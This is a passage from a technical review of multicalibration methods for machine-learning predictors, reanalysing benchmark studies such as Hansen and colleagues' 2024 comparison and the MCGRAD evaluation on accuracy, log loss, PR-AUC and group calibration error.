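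Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. For income prediction, it equalised false negative rates between women and men, but overall errors rose and the gap in false positive rates widened. For heart disease, they used data on 906 adults and compared middle-aged people with seniors on a weighted error that counted a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive. The two groups' weighted errors were already nearly equal, so little had to change. For COMPAS, they sought equal false positive rates for black and white defendants, but no solution existed. Pleiss and colleagues suggest collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher error rate, which would narrow the gap without harming anyone's predictions.

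Equalising error rates can lower performance even when calibration isn't required. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Giving each group its own threshold to equalise their error rates lowers accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. In the group with the lower base rate, the share of people labelled high risk who turn out positive falls from 68.5% to 53.9%.

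Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Suppose the forecast for each of ten winter days is an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. Nobody could have made a better forecast without knowing which days would be wet. Yet the dry days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second, so the forecasts violate equal error rates. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that as a model's loss approaches the lowest possible, the gap between groups in the average scores of people with the same outcome cannot shrink to zero unless the base rates are equal or the outcome is perfectly predictable. Accurate prediction therefore tends to produce calibration and unequal error rates, so a team that has to deliver both calibration and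 equal error rates should not attribute the whole loss in performance to calibration.

### One predictor for several populations

A trade-off between calibration and refinement also appears in multi-distribution learning, which means training a single predictor to work well for several populations, such as patients at different hospitals. The usual aim is to minimize the loss in the worst-off population. Verma and colleagues show that the best predictor by this standard is the ideal one for the most unpredictable population or mixture of populations. It is calibrated for that population or mixture, but generally not for others.

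If two hospitals of equal size have outcome rates of 70% and 10%, and no other features help predict who is affected, a predictor that does not know a patient's hospital must give everyone the same score. A score of 0.5 gives the lowest worst-case log loss across the two hospitals, but it matches neither hospital's outcome rate.

| Score | Log loss, hospital at 70% | Log loss, hospital at 10% | Average |
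|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone (the pooled rate) | 0.795 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 for everyone (best worst case) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Each hospital's own rate | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.468 |

Verma and colleagues show that the calibration error in any population is at most the difference between the lowest achievable loss in the most unpredictable population or mixture and the lowest achievable loss in that population. For the two hospitals, the bounds are 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, which exactly equal the calibration errors. A population that is easy to predict can therefore have the worst calibration. They conclude that even the optimal predictor faces a fundamental trade-off, in which better refinement for a population comes with a larger calibration error.

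Calling the trade-off "fundamental" needs some care. For a given total loss in a population, a lower refinement error leaves room for a larger calibration error simply because the loss splits into these two parts. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the argument gives no useful minimum for the calibration error. More importantly, the trade-off depends on using one predictor that cannot tell the populations apart. In the table's last row, calibrating each hospital separately lowers the loss in both, and so lowers the worst-case loss. Multicalibration works in this setting, where all groups belong to one overall population and the features, or a record of group membership, show which group each person belongs to.

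Verma and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, recalibrating the finished predictor for each population. This requires knowing which population each new case comes from and having enough outcomes from every population to estimate its correction. A small hospital that joined the shared model because it had few cases of its own may not have enough outcomes.

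## Experiments that measured accuracy

Estimation error, coarse scores and withheld training data can all make a corrected model worse, but theory does not predict how much worse on real data. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran the first large comparison of multicalibration algorithms with plain training and ordinary recalibration. They concluded that a team can face a trade-off between worst-group calibration and accuracy, and their study became the main source for that claim. However, their appendices show that HKRR, one of the multicalibration algorithms, had no trained model to correct in most of the tabular results.

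### How the comparison worked

The study used nine datasets. Five were tabular:

- ACS Income, on whether Californian adults earn more than $50,000
- Bank Marketing, on whether a Portuguese bank's clients accept an offer by phone
- Credit Default, on Taiwanese credit card holders
- HMDA, on whether Texan mortgage applications succeed
- MEPS, on whether American households make at least ten medical visits

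Two of the datasets consisted of text (toxic comments in Civil Comments and product reviews from Amazon) and two of images (celebrities' hair colour in CelebA and tumours in tissue samples in Camelyon17). For each dataset, Hansen and colleagues defined roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as women, seniors or married people over 60, each making up at least 0.5% of the data. For the Amazon reviews, each group consisted of the reviews containing a particular word, such as "book" or "garbage".

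On the tabular data they trained six kinds of model, from decision trees to small neural networks, and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times. For text and images they used larger neural networks, with up to about 90 million parameters, and did 1,700 runs. They compared HKRR and a newer family of algorithms, HJZ, with three ordinary corrections that ignore groups: Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides every score's log-odds by the same positive number, which makes all scores either more extreme or less extreme.

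HJZ, by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), treats multicalibration as a repeated game. In each round, one player looks for the group and score range where the predictions are furthest off, and the other adjusts the predictions. At least one player follows an online learning rule, which chooses each move from the results of earlier ones. Different rules give different algorithms, and Hansen and colleagues tested six of these algorithms.

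They measured calibration with the smooth calibration error (smECE), which avoids a weakness of the binned ECE. Suppose a model gives 0.499 to every positive case and 0.501 to every negative one, and the two are equally common. If a bin ends at 0.5, the ECE is about 0.5. If both scores fall in the same bin, it is 0. smECE replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma$ of width σ, which averages the residuals of cases with similar scores:

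$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[K_\sigma(t,R)\,(Y-R)\bigr]\bigr|\,dt .$$

Here $R$ is the score and $Y$ the outcome. The definition sets σ to the value at which the error equals σ, so the analyst does not have to choose it. In the example this gives about 0.02, regardless of where bin boundaries would have been. The study's main calibration measure was the highest smECE in any group, a form of worst-group calibration error.

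A multicalibration algorithm needs cases that the base model has not trained on. Hansen and colleagues therefore withheld between 1% and 100% of the training data for the correction and tried several settings for each algorithm. They reported the version with the lowest worst-group smECE on a separate validation set, regardless of its accuracy. For plain training, they used all the training data, according to their poster about the study.

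### Six models with one result

On MEPS, HKRR raised the reported accuracy of naive Bayes from 0.714 to 0.835 but lowered that of a neural network from 0.864 to 0.835. Naive Bayes treats every feature as separate evidence, so it tends to be overconfident when features overlap. HKRR seems to have improved naive Bayes because it was badly calibrated, and to have made the neural network worse because it was already good.

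HKRR has the same accuracy, 0.835, with all six base models on MEPS. Its four calibration measures and the standard deviations over five random splits of the data also match to the third decimal. This can happen when 100% of the data is withheld from base-model training, because the study then substitutes a predictor that gives everyone a probability of 1/2, as the appendix on training explains. HKRR then builds its predictions from the group labels alone. The tables do not list the share withheld for each result, but no other setting in the study would make the results identical for six different models.

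The problem extends well beyond MEPS. In 24 of the 30 combinations of tabular dataset and base model, the HKRR result is identical to the HKRR result for another base model on the same dataset. HJZ has 14 such duplicates. In a 25th HKRR case, the random forest on ACS Income, the result differs from another model's by at most 0.001 on any measure. The accuracies fit this explanation, since they are close to the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

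| Dataset | Cases | Always the more common outcome | Neural network, plain training | Neural network "after HKRR" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 195,665 | 0.589 | 0.812 | 0.615 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 0.883 | 0.901 | 0.879 |
| Credit Default | 30,000 | 0.779 | 0.819 | 0.781 |
| HMDA | 114,185 | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.754 |
| MEPS | 11,079 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.835 |

These accuracy losses come from discarding the neural network. With only group labels to work from, HKRR gives the same score to everyone who belongs to the same groups, much like the crude method of giving all members their group's base rate. Such scores did well under the selection rule because it was based only on calibration. HKRR's guarantee of lower squared error doesn't rule out these losses, because it is only relative to the starting predictor, which was 1/2 for everyone.

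On MEPS, the team would not have gained better calibration in exchange. The neural network's worst-group smECE was higher with HKRR (0.104) than with plain training (0.086). HKRR had looked better on the validation set, but the smallest group there had only about 140 people, some 20 of them positive, so chance could easily have decided which version looked best.

### Corrections that started from a trained model

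That leaves five tabular results in which HKRR corrected a trained model.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Worst-group smECE before | Worst-group smECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income, logistic regression | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| HMDA, logistic regression | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.101 | 0.040 |
| HMDA, naive Bayes | 0.808 | 0.817 | 0.165 | 0.059 |
| HMDA, random forest | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.088 | 0.047 |
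| HMDA, decision tree | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.055 | 0.051 |

Accuracy rose in three cases and fell by about half a percentage point in two. The worst-group error fell in all five, though the decision tree's improvement is within the variation between splits. These are only five results from two datasets, and they cover only the cases in which a trained model was selected.

Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with a second set of groups. On ACS Income, HKRR appears to have kept a trained model in five of the six cases this time. The neural network lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy (0.811 to 0.803), rather than the 20 it lost with the first set, and its worst-group error fell from 0.059 to 0.035. Naive Bayes gained 1.6 points. The exception was the support vector machine, whose accuracy fell from 0.784 to 0.667. That accuracy did not vary between splits, which suggests that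 HKRR again started from 1/2.

Some simple models gained more on HMDA, where the second set of groups included the type of loan and the federal agency supervising the lender. Accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.848 for naive Bayes and from 0.827 to 0.862 for logistic regression, whose worst-group error also fell from 0.168 to 0.026. A random forest reached an accuracy of 0.868 on the same data without any correction, so the features probably contained patterns that logistic regression was too simple to use, and correcting its scores group by group would have captured some of those patterns.

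HJZ changed the neural networks less. On Credit Default it too discarded the trained model, but on three other datasets the networks' accuracy stayed within 0.002 of plain training, and on HMDA it rose from 0.824 to 0.829. The worst-group error fell from 0.092 to 0.065 on HMDA, but only from 0.058 to 0.055 on ACS Income.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that tabular models with good overall calibration, such as neural networks and random forests, usually need no multicalibration step. For poorly calibrated models, isotonic regression, which has no settings to tune, often did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms. On MEPS, it raised the accuracy of naive Bayes to 0.831 and lowered its worst-group error from 0.287 to 0.122. The duplicated results weaken the study's evidence against HKRR on tabular data, because they show how one selection rule performed, not how much HKRR can improve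 a trained model. Tax and colleagues later compared MCGRAD with existing methods on benchmark datasets, measuring both predictive performance and calibration.

### What withholding training data cost

The study's main example of a trade-off is a neural network on HMDA. The most accurate version used 90% of the training data for the network and 10% for the correction. The version with the best worst-group calibration used 60% and 40%, and was about two percentage points less accurate. Hansen and colleagues note that such trade-offs were clearest when they withheld 40% to 80% of the data from training, and that most teams would withhold less.

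Their tables give two ways to separate the harm done by withholding data from the effect of the correction. The first uses a further experiment, in which they trained each model on all the training data and then ran the correction on the same cases, so no model lost any training data and none started from 1/2. The neural networks' results with HKRR were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Worst-group smECE before | Worst-group smECE after |
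|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Credit Default | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| HMDA | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| MEPS | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

The largest drop in accuracy was 0.003. Naive Bayes on MEPS still improved from 0.714 to 0.833, so that gain did not depend on discarding the model. But predicting few visits for every household gives 0.831, which is hardly worse, so the correction mainly raised the model to the level of that constant prediction.

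Reusing the training data to calibrate a model can also do harm, as it did with the random forests. A random forest fits its training cases so closely that nearly all those it scores at 0.7 may be positive. HKRR then raises such scores towards 1, which is too high for new cases. On MEPS, the forest's worst-group error rose from 0.082 to 0.221 and its accuracy fell from 0.862 to 0.848. A team that reuses data therefore needs to check the result on new cases.

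Temperature scaling offers the other way to isolate the accuracy lost by training on less data. It moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it cannot change a decision at a threshold of 0.5. If a model with temperature scaling is less accurate than the plainly trained one, the difference must come from its smaller training set. The table shows this comparison for the text and image models.

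| Dataset and model | Accuracy, plain training | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, HKRR | Worst-group smECE, plain training | Worst-group smECE, HKRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, ResNet-56 | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
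| Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.076 | 0.018 |

Withholding data accounts for the whole drop in accuracy for ResNet-50 on CelebA and DenseNet-121 on Camelyon17, since temperature scaling lowered accuracy as much as HKRR did. On the Amazon reviews, it accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.019 drop. The remaining 0.015 is the study's best evidence that the correction itself can lower accuracy. It is not conclusive, because Hansen and colleagues withheld either 20% or 40% of the data in these experiments, and they may have withheld 40% for HKRR's best version but only 20% for temperature scaling.

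Accuracy stayed about the same on Civil Comments and rose for both vision transformers. Part of the rise on Camelyon17 also appears with temperature scaling, which cannot change accuracy, so that part came from differences between training runs. These figures are averages over only three splits.

HKRR clearly reduced the worst-group error in five of the six cases, by half or more in four of them. These datasets have between 200,000 and 456,000 examples, so there was more data for estimating each group's correction. Isotonic regression, a simpler method, was still sometimes better. On Civil Comments, its worst-group error was 0.032, compared with 0.043 for HKRR, at an accuracy of 0.916. On the Amazon reviews, its worst-group error was higher, at 0.078.

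### Extensions since 2024

Jin and colleagues tested multicalibration on six tasks, three of them outside tabular data. Their tree-based correction lowered the squared error on all six. The Brier score fell from 0.226 to 0.148 for classifying skin lesions, from 0.183 to 0.143 for predicting income above $50,000, and from 0.059 to 0.052 for detecting toxic comments. The smallest change was for predicting commuting times, where the squared error fell from 0.0302 to 0.0298. The base model for that task, unlike the others, already had a low multicalibration error. Jin and colleagues see this as partial support for the 2024 study.

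Their comparison, unlike that of Hansen and colleagues, does not account for the data set aside for the correction. The base models never received that data, so some of the improvement may come from the extra cases. The base models for tabular data were also linear, which left more to correct.

The results also depend heavily on the algorithm. In the income task, the base model had a worst-group smECE of 0.282. MCBoost, which like HKRR corrects one group and score range at a time, reduced it to between 0.182 and 0.260, depending on the number of score ranges. The tree-based correction reduced it to 0.087. A single linear model that corrected only each group's average prediction did almost as well, at 0.094. A poor result for one algorithm is therefore weak evidence against multicalibration as a goal.

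It is still an open question whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data withheld for it. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) raise this question in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, citing the 2024 results. They attribute part of the data requirement to rounding the predictions at every correction step, because each score range then needs enough cases. They analyse a method in the style of Meta's MCGRAD that rounds only once, after the corrections are finished, so a team can choose the score ranges then. But their bounds do not show that the method needs less data overall, because the models fitted at each step must be more complex.

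A team might instead calibrate with data that is cheaper to label and keep its fully labelled cases for training. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, Futami and Ishida (2026) estimate calibration errors without a complete set of labelled cases. Suppose a team has a sample of known positives, a larger unlabelled sample and the overall base rate. The known positives show what share of all positives falls in each cell, and multiplying that share by the base rate gives the expected number of positives there. The average prediction in the cell requires no labels. Futami and Ishida found that such data could improve calibration even for models trained on complete labels.

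### What accuracy at one threshold leaves out

The 2024 study measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which can stay the same even when the predicted probabilities get much worse. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data on ACS Income, HKRR left the random forest's accuracy at 0.819 but raised its worst-group error from 0.050 to 0.120.

Damage to the ranking can be just as hard to see from accuracy. On Bank Marketing, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points with HKRR, from 0.901 to 0.879. None of the groups listed for that dataset had an acceptance rate above 23%, so a predictor built from group labels would rarely, if ever, give a client more than a 50% chance of accepting. It would still be right about most clients, because most refuse. But a bank that used it to choose whom to phone would lose nearly all of the neural network's information about individuals, and PR-AUC would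 show this much more clearly than accuracy.

A model can also improve without its accuracy changing. The study treated the support vector machine's yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0, so a single wrong answer made its log loss infinite. Any correction that moves such scores away from 0 and 1 makes the log loss finite, even if no decision changes. On Credit Default, with the second set of groups, HKRR reduced this model's worst-group error from 0.105 to 0.031 while its accuracy stayed at 0.819.

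Hansen and colleagues' result tables include four calibration measures and accuracy, but not log loss or PR-AUC. The engineers at Meta would not accept a worsening of either, and they cannot tell from the study whether to expect one.

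## Experiments that measured log loss and ranking

Tax and colleagues designed MCGRAD for engineers who would not accept a worse log loss or PR-AUC. On 11 public datasets, it lowered log loss by 10.4% on average and raised PR-AUC by 8.1%, and neither measure got worse on any dataset. But the base model was a logistic regression, to which MCGRAD added up to 3,290 small decision trees. Much of the improvement may have come from using a more flexible model, which could have been trained without trying to calibrate it.

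### How MCGRAD works

The user supplies a base model, labelled cases and a list of features across which calibration should hold, such as age and country. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Split the labelled cases into a training part and a validation part, and convert the base model's predictions to log-odds.
2. Fit a set of small decision trees that correct the log-odds. The trees can split on the listed features and on the current prediction.
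3. Add the trees' output to the log-odds, and multiply the sum by the one number that minimises log loss on the training part.
4. Compute log loss on the validation part. If it fell, return to step 2 with the new predictions. If it did not, discard the last round and stop.
5. Run the chosen number of rounds again on all the labelled cases.

For example, a tree that splits at a score of 0.3 and then at age 65 isolates older people with high scores, a cell that HKRR would have to search for. The trees are boosted, so each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. By default, a round has 94 trees with at most five leaves each, where a leaf is the set of cases that end up together after all the splits.

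One round is often not enough, because corrected scores fall into new cells. On a national income dataset, MCGRAD reached a log loss of 0.392 after 35 rounds, compared with 0.423 for a variant limited to one round.

The multiplication in step 3 compensates for a side effect of boosting. To limit overfitting, the algorithm adds only about 3% of each tree's correction, so the final predictions tend to be slightly less extreme than they should be. Fixing this requires multiplying all the log-odds by the same factor, which trees do poorly because a leaf adds the same amount to every score in it. One multiplication replaces many trees and leaves the ranking unchanged. Without it, log loss was about 0.5% worse on average.

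To protect scores near 0 and 1, MCGRAD also accepts a leaf only if its Hessian, the sum of $f(1-f)$ over the current predictions $f$ in the leaf, is at least 20. Since $f(1-f)$ is smaller than both $f$ and $1-f$, such a leaf must contain at least 20 expected positives and 20 expected negatives. If everyone in the leaf has a score of 0.01, that takes about 2,020 cases. A minimum of 160 cases would instead allow a leaf with 1.6 expected positives and a one-in-five chance of having none. If it had none, the trees would push its scores towards 0. On the largest prediction task, employment among 3.2 million people, the limit of 20 lowered log loss from 0.160 to 0.151 compared with a much looser limit, but it made little difference on the other tasks.

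Early stopping, in step 4, protects the base model. If the first round raises validation log loss, MCGRAD returns the original predictions. This seems to have happened on MEPS, the smallest dataset, where the variant with the looser Hessian limit matches the base model on every measure. The check is cautious, since a variant forced to run one round on MEPS lowered log loss from 0.318 to 0.315. It uses only log loss, so it protects PR-AUC only indirectly. It also offers little protection if future cases differ from the validation cases.

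MCGRAD uses features rather than a list of groups, so adding groups does not slow it down. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the method of Jin and colleagues and 5,019 for HKRR.

### The multicalibration error

To calculate the multicalibration error (MCE), an analyst sorts the $n_h$ members of each group $h$ by score and computes

$$\text{ECCE}_h=\frac{1}{n_h}\max_{i\le j}\left|\sum_{k=i}^{j}(y_k-f_k)\right|,\qquad \sigma_h=\frac{1}{n_h}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n_h}f_k(1-f_k)},\qquad \text{MCE}=\max_h\frac{\text{ECCE}_h}{\sigma_h}.$$

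In a large, perfectly calibrated group, the ratio of the cumulative calibration error, $\text{ECCE}_h$, to the chance spread, $\sigma_h$, averages about 1.6, and the maximum over many groups is higher. The logistic regression's MCE of 4.0 on MEPS is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but its MCE of 87 on the employment data is overwhelming evidence, partly because that dataset has so many cases.

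Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring multi-calibration* why dividing by $\sigma_h$ matters. They predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer, and measured calibration in up to 1,000 randomly generated groups, some with as few as ten households. Isotonic regression reduced their multicalibration measure (the MCE multiplied by the standard deviation for the whole population) from 0.057 to 0.017. But the largest error in any group without the adjustment for chance, which mostly reflected noise in tiny groups, rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

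### Results on 11 datasets

The benchmark included the five tabular datasets from the 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues and six national census tasks of 600,000 to 3.2 million people. Tax and colleagues compared MCGRAD with isotonic regression, HKRR and the discretization-free method of Jin and colleagues, which fits trees to the score and to membership in listed groups. Every method corrected the same logistic regression, whereas in much of the 2024 study HKRR apparently built its predictions from a constant.

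The table includes a version of MCGRAD restricted to "group features". The averages are calculated from the published results for each dataset, and some differ by a few tenths of a percentage point from those Tax and colleagues report.

| Method | Average improvement in log loss | Average improvement in PR-AUC | Datasets with worse log loss | Datasets with worse PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCGRAD, all features | 10.4% | 7.9% | 0 | 0 |
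| MCGRAD, group features | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Discretization-free method | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1 | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.4% | −0.9% | 1 | 10 |
| HKRR | 0.1% | −5.3% | 4 | 11 |

HKRR lowered PR-AUC on every dataset, by 14% on MEPS and 12% on Bank Marketing. It raised log loss on the four smallest datasets and lowered it on the seven largest. One would expect this from an algorithm that estimates many cell rates and then rounds the scores. More data reduces the estimation error, but rounding still gives the same score to people whom the base model had ranked correctly. Isotonic regression has a milder form of the same problem. It can tie two scores but cannot reverse their order, so ties must account for its lower PR-AUC.

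The discretization-free method lowered PR-AUC on MEPS and Credit Default, the two smallest datasets, and raised log loss on Credit Default from 0.4333 to 0.4343. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the method, because Tax and colleagues ran it with the default settings of LightGBM, the software that fits the trees. Jin and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and stopped adding trees when the loss on held-out cases stopped falling, which could have prevented such small drops in performance on small datasets.

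MCGRAD's advantage in calibration depends on which groups an analyst checks. Across a large collection of groups generated from all the features, MCGRAD reduced the MCE by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the discretization-free method, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for HKRR. Across the short list of groups from the 2024 study, the reductions were 54% for MCGRAD, 51% for the discretization-free method, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for HKRR. The discretization-free method and HKRR received that list, while MCGRAD received only the underlying features.

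### How much of the gain comes from calibration

A logistic regression adds up the separate effects of its features, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of features unless someone builds them in. MCGRAD's trees can find these combinations whether or not they relate to calibration. When discussing overfitting, Tax and colleagues note that many rounds of trees are at least as expressive as one large ensemble of the same trees. In the 2024 study, flexible models without any correction were three to four percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on two of these datasets (a neural network on ACS Income and a random forest on HMDA).

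The version with group features comes closest to separating the two explanations. Tax and colleagues do not define it, but its name suggests that its trees used only the score and the features that define the protected groups, and its results are consistent with that. On the short list of groups, it had a lower MCE than full MCGRAD on nine of the 11 datasets, but its average gain in log loss was less than a quarter as large. Calibrating the listed groups therefore did not require the trees that produced most of the gain in log loss.

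| Log loss | Base model | Isotonic regression | MCGRAD, group features | MCGRAD, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, national | 0.2257 | 0.2066 | 0.2001 | 0.1511 |
| Income, national | 0.4706 | 0.4674 | 0.4608 | 0.3924 |
| HMDA | 0.2761 | 0.2757 | 0.2746 | 0.2539 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.2433 | 0.2312 | 0.2307 | 0.2141 |
| Credit Default | 0.4333 | 0.4445 | 0.4327 | 0.4325 |

Even the smaller gain is only partly due to group information. On average, isotonic regression, which ignores groups, accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 percentage points gained by the version with group features, which leaves about one point for group information. On Bank Marketing, the two achieved nearly the same log loss. PR-AUC isolates the effect of group information better, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's predictions can improve it only through ties. The average PR-AUC gain of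 1.4% must therefore come almost entirely from reordering people according to their group features. About half of that gain comes from a single health insurance dataset, where PR-AUC rose from 0.273 to 0.293.

Calibration becomes harder to distinguish from modelling as the number of groups grows. On the national mobility data, the version with group features had an MCE of 55 across all generated groups, slightly above the base model's 52, while full MCGRAD reduced it to 6. Those groups can be defined by any of the features, so calibrating all of them means learning much of the relationship between the features and the outcome. A team could probably have obtained much of the improvement by training a better base model.

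Guy and colleagues used survey data on 10,680 households in Orange County, California, to predict whether a household had a tablet or a laptop. They trained one model on half the training data, then fitted boosted trees to the other half, using all the original features and the first model's score as inputs. They repeated this second step twice with updated scores. The table gives the share of test households that each model classified wrongly.

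| First model | Tablet, before | Tablet, isotonic | Tablet, boosted trees | Laptop, before | Laptop, isotonic | Laptop, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.2148 | 0.2025 | 0.2033 | 0.0786 | 0.0733 | 0.0865 |
| Single decision tree | 0.2075 | 0.2074 | 0.2033 | 0.0790 | 0.0803 | 0.0865 |
| Logistic regression | 0.2650 | 0.2291 | 0.2033 | 0.1087 | 0.0880 | 0.0865 |

On each task, the corrected model ended with the same error rate and multicalibration measure whichever of the three models it started from. The new trees had evidently learned the task from the features and made little or no use of the original score. The correction looked like a large improvement over logistic regression, but on laptops it made the two better models worse.

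Isotonic regression did well in these tests, but part of its gain may have come from the software's default of averaging five models trained on overlapping parts of the data. Guy and colleagues report error rates and calibration measures, but not log loss or PR-AUC.

The benefit of extra information can also be mistaken for a benefit of calibration. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the squared error for predicting people's ages from photographs fell from 0.0051 to 0.0011. But nine of the 16 groups supplied to the correction were age bands, which gave it each person's approximate age. For skin lesions, the base model was trained on images from one source, then corrected and tested on images from others, so some of the improvement may reflect adaptation to the new sources.

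Jin and colleagues' test on toxic comments is more informative. The base model was a neural network for text, and the correction added only indicators for eight identities mentioned in the comments. The worst-group smooth calibration error fell from 0.119 to 0.025, and the Brier score also fell. The comparison did not include ordinary recalibration, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required group information. They did not report log loss or PR-AUC either.

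None of the three studies ran a full, fair comparison, which would start from a well-tuned, flexible model that already uses all the features. One copy of the model would get a separate correction for each group. Another would use the same extra cases for further training and for one recalibration that ignores groups. The difference between the two would show what group calibration adds beyond other uses of the same data. A third copy could get the group correction with group labels shuffled at random, to show how much harm comes from estimating so many rates.

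### Why the benchmark seems to contradict the 2024 study

Tax and colleagues write that their results contradict two observations by Hansen and colleagues: that multicalibration can reduce predictive performance, and that isotonic regression often does about as well as specialised methods.

The benchmark's results for HKRR support the earlier study on the trade-off. HKRR reduced the MCE for the listed groups by 36% but lowered PR-AUC on all 11 datasets. MCGRAD avoided the trade-off under more favourable conditions. It could use every feature, stopped when validation log loss stopped improving, and corrected a linear model that left a lot of room for improvement. Hansen and colleagues had selected versions by worst-group calibration, regardless of the effect on accuracy, and many of their base models were more flexible. The benchmark did not include a strong model, so the two studies do not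 disagree about whether group calibration harms one.

The studies disagree about isotonic regression partly because their datasets differ in size. Both report worst-group smooth calibration error, so their results can be compared directly. On MEPS, isotonic regression had the lowest error of any method in the benchmark, at 0.071. On Credit Default it matched MCGRAD, at 0.054. MCGRAD did somewhat better on HMDA, at 0.037 against 0.046. The large differences appeared on national datasets, such as the one on health insurance, where the error was 0.078 with isotonic regression and 0.011 with MCGRAD. With millions of cases, an algorithm can estimate group differences that noise would hide in a dataset of 11,000.

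### Neural networks calibrated in separate parts

In earlier experiments, Durfee and colleagues used more flexible models, training neural networks of three sizes on five datasets. They then used a shallow decision tree to divide the cases into parts with high and low rates of positive outcomes, and applied Platt scaling separately in each part, using cases that the network had not trained on. AUROC rose in every comparison, by 0.09% to 2.8% of its previous value. The table gives averages for the three best networks of the smallest and largest size.

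| Dataset | Small, before | Small, after | Large, before | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.7758 | 0.7816 | 0.7716 | 0.7814 |
| Census income | 0.8976 | 0.9021 | 0.9007 | 0.9027 |
| Credit Default | 0.7784 | 0.7798 | 0.7783 | 0.7794 |
| Higgs boson detection | 0.7801 | 0.7816 | 0.7747 | 0.7775 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.6915 | 0.6937 | 0.6679 | 0.6824 |

This is a better test of the ranking argument than adding trees to a logistic regression. Platt scaling fits only two numbers in each part and preserves the order within that part as long as the fitted slope is positive, so the gain must come from comparisons between parts, as the optimal-ranking theorem predicts. However, Durfee and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to combining the network with the decision tree, so it does add a small second model. They did not test how much the network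 would have gained from training on the calibration cases. The parts were also chosen for their different outcome rates, so there may be less to correct in protected groups.

The pattern of gains mostly fits their explanation that overconfident networks underuse simple group differences. Larger networks usually gained more, as did small networks trained without measures against overfitting. On the diabetes data, however, small networks with such measures gained 2.0%, while those without them gained only 0.3%. Some gains also only made up for a poor choice of model. On the same data, correction raised the large networks' AUROC from 0.668 to 0.682, but the small networks had reached 0.692 without correction.

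### Face verification and calibration without group labels

Face verification systems decide whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system accepts a pair if the embeddings are similar enough. The same similarity can correspond to different match probabilities for different groups.

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) compares several corrections for this. Its main accuracy measure is the share of genuine matches accepted when the threshold lets through one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Like AUROC, this share depends only on the ranking, so applying one increasing map to all pairs cannot change it. The table covers two recognition networks (ArcFace R100 and AdaFace) and three sets of photographs (RFW with 24,000 pairs, BFW with hundreds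 of thousands, and LFW with 6,000).

| Correction | RFW, R100 | RFW, AdaFace | BFW, R100 | LFW, R100 | LFW, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.617 | 0.708 | 0.878 | 0.629 | 0.887 |
| One curve per known demographic group | 0.638 | 0.742 | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.893 |
| One curve per learned cluster | 0.659 | 0.718 | 0.879 | 0.669 | 0.883 |
| Logistic regression on the embeddings | 0.637 | 0.707 | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.891 |
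| Neural network on the embeddings | 0.607 | 0.686 | 0.871 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

The correction for known groups is close to a pure test of group calibration, since it adds only the group labels and a simple curve for each group. It raised the share of accepted matches by two to three percentage points on RFW, which has four ethnic groups, but made almost no difference on BFW and had mixed effects on LFW. Small differences on LFW mean little because Brown and Russell average their results over ten test sets with only 600 LFW pairs each, too few to allow even one false positive at a rate of one in 1,000.

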